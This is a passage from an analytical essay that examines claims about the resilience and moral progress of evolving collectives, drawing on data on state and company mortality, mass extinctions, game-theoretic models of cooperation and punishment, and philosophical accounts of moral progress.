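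The pattern also doesn't match Smart's comparison with embryos, because these states became more vulnerable from the start.

The risk to young states may have been higher than it looks, because a kingdom that lasted five years is less likely to appear in the records than one that lasted two hundred. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, describes an earlier analysis by Samuel Arbesman of 42 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp objects that Arbesman left out some empires of the period and all later ones. I give the newer sample more weight because it is much larger, but neither study suggests that states become safer with age.

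The end of a state can also mean several things. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, describes a strict version of the data in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The centre planned to record separately whether each state collapsed, changed form, fell to a conqueror or changed dynasty. A peasant might hardly notice a new dynasty but would notice an invasion.

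Firms offer a much larger sample. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Many companies were still alive in 2009, and leaving them out would have made lifespans look shorter than they were.

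The researchers dealt with this by multiplying yearly survival rates. For example, if 10% of companies disappear in their first year and 5% of the rest in their second, the chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. A company that still exists when the records end counts as a survivor for every year observed, so no one has to guess when it will disappear. By this method, half the companies disappeared within about 10.5 years. Among only those that had disappeared by 2009, half did so within 7 years.

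A company's risk of disappearing barely changed with age in every sector examined. With a half-life of ten years, a constant risk is about 6.7% a year, whether a company has been listed for two years or thirty. This doesn't support the ageing reading, but it doesn't show that individual companies stay equally strong either. The average risk could also stay flat if companies were getting weaker at about the same rate as sorting removed the frail ones.

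What counts as "death" is even less clear for companies than for states. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A rival may buy a company because it is failing or because it is very good. The risk was roughly constant for both mergers and other exits, but "other exits" included companies that simply left the stock market.

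New firms may follow a different pattern from listed ones, which have usually survived some years before joining a stock market. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) finds that mortality is high among new firms and falls with age, as in human infancy, and suggests that a large company can compensate when one department gets into trouble. Some very old firms also seem unusually safe. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a constant risk of 10% a year, only about one company in 22,000 would last a century. Yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted hundreds of years, and the Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi survived from 578 until 2006. Survival sorting could explain both the falling risk among new firms and the few ancient ones, even if no firm became stronger.

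### Catastrophes as a source of strength

Smart argues that collapses and extinctions help networks in the long run. In his replies to Alex, he calls catastrophes "catalytic" and describes well-built networks as "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from shocks instead of just resisting them. Evo Devo Universe makes the more careful claim that life gains new abilities under "right-sized stress". This certainly happens in bodies, since exercise strengthens muscles and vaccines train the immune system. But in slides for the IETF, which sets technical standards for the Internet, an engineer conjectured that antifragile systems are also "robust yet fragile", like Carlson and Doyle's forest.

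Smart's main example is mass extinction. He says that mass extinctions destroyed most species but preserved most of life's genetic diversity, especially in the genes that control development, and that new diversity began to evolve faster immediately afterwards. The claim that genetic diversity survived is plausible, because very different animals share many of those genes. But keeping existing diversity shows that the network is resilient, not that it is antifragile.

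The second part is doubtful. After the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, complex marine ecosystems took 8 or 9 million years to recover, according to Zhong-Qiang Chen and Michael Benton (2012). James Kirchner and Anne Weil (2000) found that the appearance of new genera and families typically peaked about 10 million years after an extinction, though gaps in the fossil record may exaggerate the delay. Mammals eventually benefited from the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs because it removed their competitors, but elephants would be as helpless against another asteroid as those dinosaurs were.

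Judging catastrophes only by the survivors can also mislead. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models a planet where intelligent life requires several improbable steps and catastrophes can undo them. The title is easy to misread as saying that catastrophes make intelligent life arrive sooner on average. Suppose, in a simplified version, that two steps must happen in order, each with a 10% chance in any period. Without catastrophes, the second step follows the first after 10 periods on average, and completing both takes 20. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of undoing the first step whenever the second fails to happen, completing both takes 65 periods on average. But when the second step finally happens, it comes on average only about 1.8 periods after the latest occurrence of the first, because slower attempts rarely escape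 a catastrophe.

Observers on such a planet would see rapid progress in their recent past and might conclude that catastrophes had helped, even though catastrophes had made the whole process more than three times as long. The smooth acceleration that impresses Smart may appear partly because we are looking back from a planet where the steps happened to succeed.

Evidence from human history better supports Smart's view. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to estimate the rise and fall of populations in 16 regions over as much as 30,000 years. Populations that had suffered more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them faster. The study tests a claim close to Smart's, but archaeologists can measure recovery only where enough people remained to leave something behind, so it may underrepresent places that people abandoned for good.

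People can also learn from a specific disaster. After a tsunami in 1907, people on the Indonesian island of Simeulue made songs and stories about running to the hills when the sea withdraws. The 2004 tsunami killed about seven of some 78,000 islanders. Chile, which has frequent earthquakes, tightened its building rules after earlier disasters, and a very large earthquake there in 2010 killed about 500 people. A much weaker one in Haiti a few weeks earlier had killed at least 100,000. Port-au-Prince had not had a comparable earthquake since 1770, but Haiti was also far poorer than Chile and its earthquake struck closer to the capital, so experience explains only part of the difference.

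Other shocks have destroyed the means of learning from them. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned around 1200 BC, their scribes disappeared, and Greeks had no writing for about four centuries. Writing survived elsewhere in Smart's wider network, and Greeks later adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The University of Exeter, where some of Scheffer's co-authors work, says that the societies that survived other crises and lasted much longer "had to reinvent themselves".

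Nobody has a measure for shocks to civilizations that is equivalent to the dose of a vaccine. A doctor can specify the dose before giving it and can find out whether a larger one does harm. Without such a measure, it is easy to call any of these shocks "right-sized" after a recovery and too large after a collapse.

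## How selection can favour cooperation, and towards whom

A collective can be intelligent and well protected and still treat people badly, so the moral part of Smart's claim needs its own test. Biologists have found several ways in which selection can favour helping, even though an animal that gives food or effort to others would seem likely to leave fewer offspring than one that takes help and gives none. Each works only under certain conditions, which also determine who gets the help.

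### Relatives, regular partners and people of good repute

Suppose helping someone costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives the other person 3. Two people who help each other each end up 2 ahead. But if they meet only once, each does better by refusing, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other helps and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) calls the benefit *b* and the cost *c*, and sets out the conditions that must hold for helpers to do well anyway.

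One possibility is that the two are relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative if

*rb* > *c*

where *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in one is also in the other because of recent shared ancestry. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it pays to help a full sibling (1.5 is more than 1) but not a half-sibling (0.75). Hamilton's rule helps explain why sterile worker ants raise their mother's young. It explains much less of human life, because people's networks of cooperation are much broader than their families, as *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points out.

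Unrelated people can help each other if they expect to meet again, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose two people help at their first meeting and then copy what the other did last time. After each meeting, there is a chance *w* that they will meet again, so they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average and each gains 2/(1 − *w*). A cheat gets 3 at the first meeting and nothing after that. Helping gains more than cheating if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, which here is one third. If *w* is a half, for example, each of two helpers gains 4 on average, while a cheat gains 3.

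Reciprocity gives a merchant a reason to deal fairly with a foreigner who comes every spring, but not with a traveller passing through or anyone too weak to return a favour. It is also hard to establish, because a lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 to every new partner. Reciprocators need to deal mostly with one another at first.

Reputation can protect people who never meet twice. Suppose everyone helps a stranger unless they know he has refused to help others, and let *q* be the chance that they know. A cheat then gains 3(1 − *q*) on average, while an honest person, who both gives and receives help, gains 2. The honest person does better if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, again one third. This condition is harder to meet in a large society. If each person can keep track of 150 others, the chance of knowing someone's record is about 75% in a village of 200 but only 15% in a town of 1,000.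 *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* cites the difficulty of keeping track as one reason why reputation alone cannot explain cooperation in large societies. Written credit records and online ratings make it easier, but most societies in history had neither.

### Punishment

Punishment can make strangers cooperate even if they will never meet again and know nothing about each other. If the expected penalty for refusing to help is more than the 1 unit a helper gives up, people do better by helping. But someone has to impose the penalty, and people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others are also free riders, because they benefit from the punishment without the trouble of carrying it out (Henrich and Boyd, 2001).

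Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found a partial solution. Cooperating puts an individual at the same disadvantage however many others cooperate, but the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as cheats become rare, because hardly any are left to punish. A weak advantage for well-disciplined groups can then maintain punishment.

People can also learn to punish together. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Punishing a free rider worked better the more people joined in. Each group left written advice, which the researchers read aloud to the next group, and successive groups became better at coordinating punishment.

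| Route to cooperation | Condition for helping to pay | If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Relatedness above *c*/*b* | Full siblings but not half-siblings | Close relatives |
| Repeated dealings | Chance of meeting again above *c*/*b* | Above one third | Regular partners who can repay |
| Reputation | Chance of knowing a person's record above *c*/*b* | Above one third | People with a good name |
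| Punishment | Expected penalty above *c* | Above 1 | Whoever the rule protects |

Punishment seems to be the best hope for inclusive morality, but it can enforce exclusion just as easily. A village can fine people for turning away beggars or for feeding them, as easily as it can for failing to repair the well.

### Rules that harm the people who keep them

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) includes a model in which people punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish. Any rule can then last once it is common, even if it benefits no one.

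For example, a village of 100 families might forbid trade with a nearby group of outcasts. Each family loses 10 days' income a year by obeying. A family that trades with the outcasts has a 60% chance of being caught and fined 25 days' income, so its expected penalty is 15 days' income, more than it loses by obeying. Every family therefore obeys, although the village as a whole loses 1,000 days' income a year and the outcasts probably lose more. Even a family that disapproves of the rule would help collect fines, because refusing brings the same penalty. Enforcing the rule costs almost nothing because nobody breaks it.

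Changing this takes many families acting together. If the expected penalty is proportional to the share of families willing to enforce the rule, the penalty falls below 10 days once more than a third of them stop enforcing it. Something similar happened with foot-binding in China. Parents broke and bound their daughters' feet because they feared the girls would otherwise not find husbands. From the late nineteenth century, families in some places joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted for centuries, but in many of these places it ended within about a generation.

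Smart thinks people are less and less free to do evil because they restrain one another. But mutual restraint can also stop people from doing good, as in the village. Competition with villages that have more sensible rules might eventually remove the rule, but if villages replaced one another as slowly as New Guinea clans did, that could take centuries.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* disputes the "anything else" result, questioning whether real people punish those who fail to punish. Experiments suggest that they seldom do. But in the model in Fowler's *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (2005), even very light or infrequent punishment of this kind is enough.

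Fowler objects instead that people can often leave. His model includes loners, who neither contribute to a joint project nor share in it. Without punishment, contributors do better than loners and replace them, cheats then exploit the contributors until the project collapses, and the loners return. Punishers can break this cycle and take over, but only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the cost of contributing, and joining the project leaves people better off than staying out. The villagers in the example would do better by moving somewhere without the rule, so in Fowler's model the rule could not last.

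This argument works well for clubs and hunting parties, but less well for the cruellest rules, whose victims usually can't leave. A six-year-old Chinese girl facing footbinding could not move to a village without the practice, and slaves who ran away risked terrible punishments. The model also counts only the payoffs of people who could join the joint project. A pirate gang is a joint project that pays its members better than fishing, so punishment could keep pirates honest with one another while they robbed everyone else.

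Punishment can also limit the evolution of altruism. According to *Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection*, it makes selfish people behave better, so groups with many altruists lose much of their advantage over other groups. The model implies that a well-policed society may behave better than its neighbours without having kinder members, so its behaviour could worsen when the police are absent.

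### How separate organisms became one

The most complete cooperation in nature is inside bodies. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how units that once reproduced separately became parts of larger ones. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, cells formed animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) argue that each step happened because the parts could do something together that none could do alone, such as divide up tasks. They call this synergy, and regard it as the cause of cooperation rather than its result.

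Synergy explains why cooperation would be useful, but cheats could still have ruined it. Corning and Szathmáry cite the biologist David Queller, who distinguished two kinds of transition. In "fraternal" transitions, the parts are close relatives. Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilized egg, so *r* in Hamilton's rule is close to 1, and a skin cell that dies to protect the body protects copies of its own genes in the eggs or sperm.

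In "egalitarian" transitions, the parts are unrelated, so something other than kinship has to align their interests. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They can't survive on their own, and in most animals they pass only from mother to offspring. A mitochondrion therefore has descendants only if its host does. The alignment isn't perfect, because male animals and pollen usually don't pass mitochondria on. In wild thyme, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it with more resources for seeds.

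In these transitions, cooperation became reliable because the parts largely lost the ability to reproduce independently. Few people would want a society that worked this way. Cooperation among the parts also need not make the larger unit gentler to anything outside it. A wolf's cells cooperate very well, which makes the wolf better at killing deer. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies the usual explanations of cooperation, including kinship and reciprocity, to tumours, whose cells may help one another at the expense of the body.

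### Stewart's managers

John Stewart has built a general theory of progress on these transitions. In *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), he points out that three billion years ago cooperation extended across about a millionth of a metre, the width of an early cell, and that people now cooperate across the whole planet. He expects the scale of cooperation to keep growing: "Cooperators will inherit the earth, and eventually the universe."

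Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, explains cooperation by what he calls management. A manager is anything that can reward group members who cooperate and suppress those who cheat. His examples are a company that pays its productive employees and fires the idle ones, a government that funds an army and jails thieves, and RNA molecules that may have controlled the chemistry of the earliest cells. Members can also share the management, as in insect colonies, where each worker inherits a tendency to police the others. Once a manager ensures that members gain more by cooperating than by cheating, nobody has to be unselfish. Managed groups can then outcompete unmanaged ones and become the members of still larger groups.

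Ten farmers who share a canal illustrate the theory. Each can do 1 unit of maintenance, which produces 3 units of extra crops divided equally among all ten. A farmer who does the work gets back only 0.3 of a unit, so without a manager nobody does any. If a manager fines idlers more than 0.7 of a unit, everyone works and each farmer gains a net 2 units, for a total of 20.

The theory explains why the farmers work but not who gets the 20 units. The manager could take 19 of them and still leave every farmer slightly better off than before. A manager who can also stop the farmers from leaving might take even more. The alliance Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC had this problem. Athens managed the fleet and treasury and was good at suppressing free riders. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it to stay. Contributions to the common defence gradually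 turned into tribute.

Stewart argues that competition between organizations limits plunder by managers, because a plundered organization should lose to a better-run rival. This between-group selection may need a long time and many rivals. An exploitative organization can also win, as Athens did for several decades.

Stewart is more careful than Smart about calling any of this moral. He writes in *Evolution's Arrow* that evolution makes organisms more competitive, which need not be an improvement by human standards. If an animal evolved to terrorize others of its species to get more food, that would count as progress in his sense. Nation states count as an advance on tribes because they have replaced tribes over most of the planet, although he thinks tribe members may have been happier.

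### Generosity and war

The routes to cooperation described so far explain why people might be decent to members of their own group, but not how they treat outsiders. A simulation in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) suggests that generosity towards group members and hostility towards outsiders may have evolved together because each made the other advantageous.

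The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, designed to resemble hunter-gatherers who lived more than about 7,000 years ago. Each person inherits two traits. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which their group shares equally, while non-altruists give up nothing. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, and tolerant people are not. If two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, for instance through trade. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial will fight, since the rest either aren't hostile to outsiders or won't risk their lives for the group.

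In each generation, every group meets another. The chance that the meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If three quarters of each group are tolerant, 56% of meetings are peaceful and 44% are hostile. A hostile meeting can lead to war only if one group has a larger share of fighters. The chance that it does is the difference between the two shares, so if 70% of one group and 50% of the other are fighters, the chance is 20%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on each side, and the stronger side either wins or draws. If it wins, half of the losers' survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places. Later in each generation, a quarter of the young move to a random group.

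Altruism and parochialism are both bad for the individual. Altruists make sacrifices that mostly benefit other people, parochial people miss the gains from trade, and fighters may die. Yet the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions.

| | Peaceful condition | Warlike condition |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial people | about 15% | about 85% |
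| People who are both | 4% | about two thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | about three quarters |

In the warlike condition, groups with many fighters tended to destroy groups with fewer, which more than made up for the fighters' losses within their own groups. This happened even though only about 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of living peoples. The population occasionally switched between the two conditions, and a switch to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

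Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and are friendly to others, would come closest to inclusive morality, but they hardly ever became common in the simulation. This result matters most for Smart's claim. The simulation instead favoured either people who got on with outsiders and made few sacrifices for anyone, or people who made sacrifices for their group and hated outsiders. The population also did not settle where people were best off. In a group of only altruists, each member gains a net 0.01, whereas peace with a wholly tolerant group is worth up to 0.026.

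Choi and Bowles say they have shown only that the traits in their model could have evolved together, not that they did. Nobody has found genes like the ones in the model. It also leaves out reciprocity, reputation and punishment, any of which might keep tolerant people generous. Choi and Bowles note that teaching can redirect or even override human parochialism.

Experiments have found parts of the pattern in real people. Choi and Bowles cite one in Papua New Guinea, in which participants gave more to members of their own language group. When the victim was from their own group, participants also punished a stingy outsider more severely than a stingy member of their group. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished free riders in their group more when the group was competing with another. Rivalry apparently makes people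 stricter with their own side, which could improve cooperation within a group without making its members kinder to outsiders.

### When outsiders are worth more as partners

Whether it pays to attack the neighbours depends on how likely the attack is to succeed and what peace is worth. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *V* the value of what the winners would take, *K* the cost of fighting and *T* the value of continued peace. An attack pays if

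*pV* − *K* > *T*

Suppose a group's neighbours have goods worth 20, a war would cost 6, and trade with them is worth 4. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 50%. If trade becomes worth 8, the chance has to be above 70%. So more trade makes peace more attractive, particularly if both sides expect the trade to last for years. But if the attackers are 95% certain to win, trade has to be worth more than 13 for peace to be the better choice.

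The Dutch East India Company faced both situations in the seventeenth century. In the Banda Islands, the main source of the world's nutmeg, the people were few and badly armed, and they annoyed the company by selling to its rivals. In 1621 its soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants, and it then grew nutmeg with slave labour. Japan was much too strong to conquer, so the company's traders accepted confinement to a tiny artificial island at Nagasaki. The company stayed there for more than 150 years because the trade was profitable. It probably treated the two peoples differently because of their relative strength, not because it sent kinder employees to Japan.

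In the simulation, wars became less frequent when nearly every group had many fighters, because evenly matched groups avoided fighting. But most of their meetings were still hostile, so they gained little from each other. Choi and Bowles note that real groups that avoided hostility could use land that enemies would have left empty as a buffer, and share risks over long distances. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, for example, exchange gifts with partners who may live 200 kilometres away, and can stay with them when food or water runs short at home.

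In the simulation, more migration between groups made them more alike, which reduced war but also reduced generosity within groups. Culture may weaken the effect on war. If migrants adopt local customs, as refugees in New Guinea may have done, they may learn to dislike a new set of foreigners.

A shared threat can unite groups that have little else in common, but the alliance may not outlast the threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia in 480 BC and were at war about twenty years later. Modern threats to the whole planet may last longer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to ban trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty for leaving, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its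 target. Both cases fit Stewart's emphasis on suppressing free riders.

None of these conditions does much to protect people who have nothing to trade and cannot fight back. A powerful neighbour might still protect them because it cares what outsiders think or because its own citizens insist, but the protection then depends on what those outsiders and citizens value.

### Whether the scale will keep growing

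Stewart thinks cooperation will spread further because the largest organizations, whatever their size, could still gain by cooperating with one another. He expects nuclear weapons and global warming to push countries towards a global government that rewards cooperation and suppresses free riding. He then expects expansion into space and alliances with other inhabited planets. He admits that the move to global government may fail and that civilization might end this century.

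The potential benefits of cooperation aren't enough to bring it about, as Stewart's own discussion of bacteria shows. He suggests that many have remained single cells because they live in places where a larger body wouldn't fit, such as the gaps between soil particles, so no form of management can make cooperation worthwhile. This is plausible, but the same could be true of governments. If supervising a continent takes more resources than its people gain from unity, the continent will stay divided or split up again, as many empires have.

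Andrew Smith, in *Evolution's Quiver*, accepts most of Stewart's theory but not the idea that progress is inevitable. He compares bacteria to bicycles, which remain popular because they suit some purposes better than cars do. He also notes that it is hard to replace cars in cities designed around them, even when something else would work better. Smith's version of the theory resembles the leading-edge reading of Smart's claim, in which only some lineages advance.

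Stewart also concedes that selection among rival organizations cannot produce a global one, because there will only ever be one at a time on Earth. People will have to build it deliberately and make sure that it does not exploit anyone. He hopes it will make war between nations as unthinkable as war between US states, but those states fought a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people about seventy years after they accepted a common government. Their constitution also required free states to return people who escaped from slave states, so cooperation on a larger scale made it harder for enslaved people to escape.

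## Whether selected cooperation amounts to moral progress

Selection can favour cooperation that isn't morally good. Slave owners may cooperate to catch runaways, and their society may last longer as a result, but their cooperation makes life worse for the people they own.

Stewart, whose theory predicts ever wider cooperation, distinguishes survival from goodness. He thinks whether organisms have become more competitive is an objective question, even if it is hard to answer, but that progress in human terms can be defined in as many ways as there are sets of human values. He doesn't take the twentieth century's wars, the largest in history, as evidence against evolutionary progress. This distinction defends his own theory against the objection that such wars disprove progress, but it doesn't defend Smart's claim, which is about ethics and empathy.

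Philosophers have long warned against inferring what ought to be from what is. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals do this without explaining how. In 1893 the biologist Thomas Huxley pointed out that thieves follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. *Evolution to Autonomy*, an essay that defends evolutionary ethics, quotes the historian Paul Farber, who found an "enormous gulf" between actions that promote survival and actions that people consider moral. The essay tries to connect the two by arguing that evolution gave humans an unusual ability to choose for themselves, which makes autonomy the natural goal of human life. Autonomy is an attractive goal, but evolution also made people good at lying, so the essay needs a reason other than evolution for preferring autonomy to deceit.

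Defining "moral" as whatever sustains a collective would close the gap only by making "surviving collectives are moral" true by definition. Sparta lasted for centuries partly by terrorizing the helots, its enslaved farm workers, and under this definition the terror was moral for as long as it worked. Smart doesn't adopt this definition, but he comes close when he identifies network ethics by its power to hold civilizations together. To avoid the problem, he would have to describe the ethics first and then show that it has this effect.

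### What people everywhere call good

In *Morality as Natural History* (2004), Oliver Scott Curry argues that moral values are the goals of traits that evolved for cooperation, a definition that evidence can test. His standard is the common good, not survival, so although he thinks good goals happen to be natural, he doesn't have to approve of everything natural. Jealous rage, for example, may have helped some of our ancestors have children, but it does nothing for the common good.

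Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a later version of the theory. They started from situations in which people can all gain by cooperating, and derived seven kinds of behaviour that should count as good in every culture:

- helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours
- being brave and deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property

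The researchers then searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages in which people judged these behaviours. All but one of the 962 judgements they found were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* also reports that most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region.

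This is good evidence that people everywhere value cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of nothing else. The researchers looked only for these seven behaviours, so they could not discover other kinds of rules, such as those about food or cruelty to animals. The list also doesn't cover how to treat outsiders. A band of raiders could be brave, obey its chief and share the loot fairly. TVOL (2018), an online magazine about evolution, concludes from the study that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good, but people who agree on that may still disagree about whose good is included.

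If Curry is right, his result is also a problem for Smart. Small bands and large kingdoms both already approve of these behaviours, so approval can't be what distinguishes the societies that lasted, and it has little room to grow. Any moral trend would have to be in how well people live up to these values or whom they apply them to.

### Moral codes as tools

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology, which he thinks began tens of thousands of years ago when members of small bands discussed how to live together. They cared about one another, but not reliably enough to prevent constant quarrels, so they agreed on rules. The original function of ethics was to remedy these failures of altruism. A moral code, like a tool, can therefore work better or worse, even if there is no perfect code for it to approach.

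For example, two hunters may fight over a carcass until their band agrees that whoever hit the animal first should divide the meat. This rule stops the fighting but leaves a sick neighbour hungry. If the band later adds a share for anyone too ill to hunt, its moral code works better on Kitcher's account, whether or not the band outlasts its rivals.

Much depends on what counts as a failure of altruism. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell take Kitcher to mean that progress occurs when a change benefits both sides of a conflict. On that reading, better treatment of people who can neither contribute nor retaliate, such as some severely disabled people, would not count as progress. Kitcher argues that neglecting the world's poor has become dangerous because they can increasingly get the means to strike back. Buchanan and Powell answer that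 the poor themselves still suffer most of the harm from this neglect.

Kitcher also suggests that by domesticating animals, people formed a larger society with them and came to care about their interests. This is plausible for a sheepdog but not for a battery hen. He could say instead that ignoring any creature's serious needs is a failure of altruism, even if the creature is in no position to object. That would include the hen, but the standard would then be concern for everyone, and a group can often survive without such concern.

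The philosopher Hanno Sauer also thinks that morality can improve without heading for a known destination. In *Moral Teleology* (2023) he argues that the right institutions can push societies towards moral improvement even if nobody guides the process and history has no purpose. Courts that have to publish their reasons might do this. Lawyers attack the worst arguments, later judges abandon them, and after a century the law may be fairer than any one judge intended.

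This is probably the closest recent philosophy comes to Smart's view. But the improvement would come from institutions that expose and correct mistakes, and a society can survive losing them. We also need a standard of fairness to tell whether the law has improved, because a court could get steadily better at justifying the power of the people who appoint it.

### Where reasoning leads

Peter Singer gave a different explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), and Sauer calls the expanding circle the dominant account of moral progress. Singer accepts that selection produced concern for relatives and for partners who return favours. He argues that it also produced the ability to reason, because reasoning helped people find food and avoid danger, and that people could then use this ability for other purposes.

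Someone who wants a larger share of the food can't persuade the others by saying "because it's for me". He has to give a reason they could accept, such as that he did more of the work, and they can then use the same reason when they have done more. People who argue like this come to accept that, within the group, one person's interests don't matter more than another's just because they are his. They can then ask why the group's interests should matter more than those of outsiders, and "because it's us" is no better an answer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who get on may travel much further than they intended.

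Darwin had suggested something similar in *The Descent of Man* (1871). As tribes joined into nations, he thought, people would see by the "simplest reason" that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep them from extending it to all nations.

Buchanan and Powell think Darwin was on the right track but had shown only how wider concern was possible. People could reason for tens of thousands of years before large numbers of them accepted that outsiders had rights, so something else must explain the timing. People can also become consistent without widening their concern. A man who pampers his dog and eats pigs can spare the pigs, but he can also care less about the dog, or look for a difference between dogs and pigs that justifies what he already does, as slaveholders did when they claimed that Africans were less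 rational than Europeans.

Singer still offers Smart one of his better arguments. If Singer is right, a collective that became more intelligent would also tend to become more inclusive. But the argument depends on people having to justify themselves to one another, so a ruler who never has to give reasons could be very intelligent without becoming more inclusive.

### Concern as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell think that standard theories of selection don't explain how inclusive many people's morality has become. They call this the "inclusivist anomaly". Many people now believe that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, that race and sex should make no difference to a person's rights, that all humans have rights against their own governments, and that those who cannot contribute matter too. They also accept financial costs to act on these beliefs, for instance by funding services for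 disabled people or banning profitable experiments on great apes.

Early groups that acted on such beliefs should have been at a disadvantage. They would have had less meat and fewer skins, and more ruthless neighbours could have exploited their restraint. Buchanan and Powell also consider whether inclusive morality could be a misfire of instincts that evolved in small bands, with news from distant countries arousing sympathy that once benefited only relatives and companions. They accept that this plays some part, but many killers in the Rwandan genocide murdered their neighbours with machetes, so being close to a victim doesn't guarantee sympathy.

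They also reject selection among cultures as an explanation. People tend to copy customs that are already common or that prestigious people follow. This could help explain how human rights spread, but not how they became common or prestigious in the first place. The spread of inclusive customs also doesn't show that they are fitter. Unless we can say which conditions made them fitter, the explanation is circular.

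This last point is right, but Buchanan and Powell may dismiss cultural selection too quickly. A country that educates girls has more skilled workers, and one that tolerates religious minorities may attract talented refugees from its rivals. Advantages like these could explain part of the anomaly, but they explain much less about the treatment of animals or of people who will never be able to work. The treatment of animals has also improved less than the laws suggest, since people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them raised in crowded sheds.

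In their own explanation, Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets if they detect chemicals from predators while they are developing. Armour takes energy and slows the fleas down, so fleas in safe water don't grow it. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility similarly protected people from raids, infection and competition for food, but deprived them of trade, allies and marriage partners. Selection would then have favoured people who could adjust to their surroundings, and the more signs of danger they met as they grew up, the more exclusive they would have become.

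Safety lets people use what Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity, the ability to examine their moral rules and change them even when the new rules are bad for survival. But safety alone doesn't make people inclusive. They also need ways to share evidence and arguments, such as widespread literacy and a free press. Buchanan and Powell's theory therefore includes something like Singer's reasoning but explains why it had so little effect for so long. They call inclusive morality a luxury good because it is likely to become common and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous.

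The evidence for this is suggestive, but some of it is ambiguous. Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) in which one person offers a stranger a share of some money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People in societies with developed markets made fairer offers. But the strangers came from the same community, so the experiments don't show how people treat outsiders. The experiments also measured experience of trade rather than safety, and people who trade a lot may be fair because they have learned that fairness benefits them.

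Buchanan and Powell also rely on Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill (2012), who found that people in countries with more infectious disease were more attached to their own groups and more hostile to others. Joshua Tybur and colleagues (2016) later surveyed people in 30 countries and found that disease correlated more strongly with support for traditional rules than with support for barriers between groups. Disease may therefore make people more conformist without making them much more hostile to outsiders.

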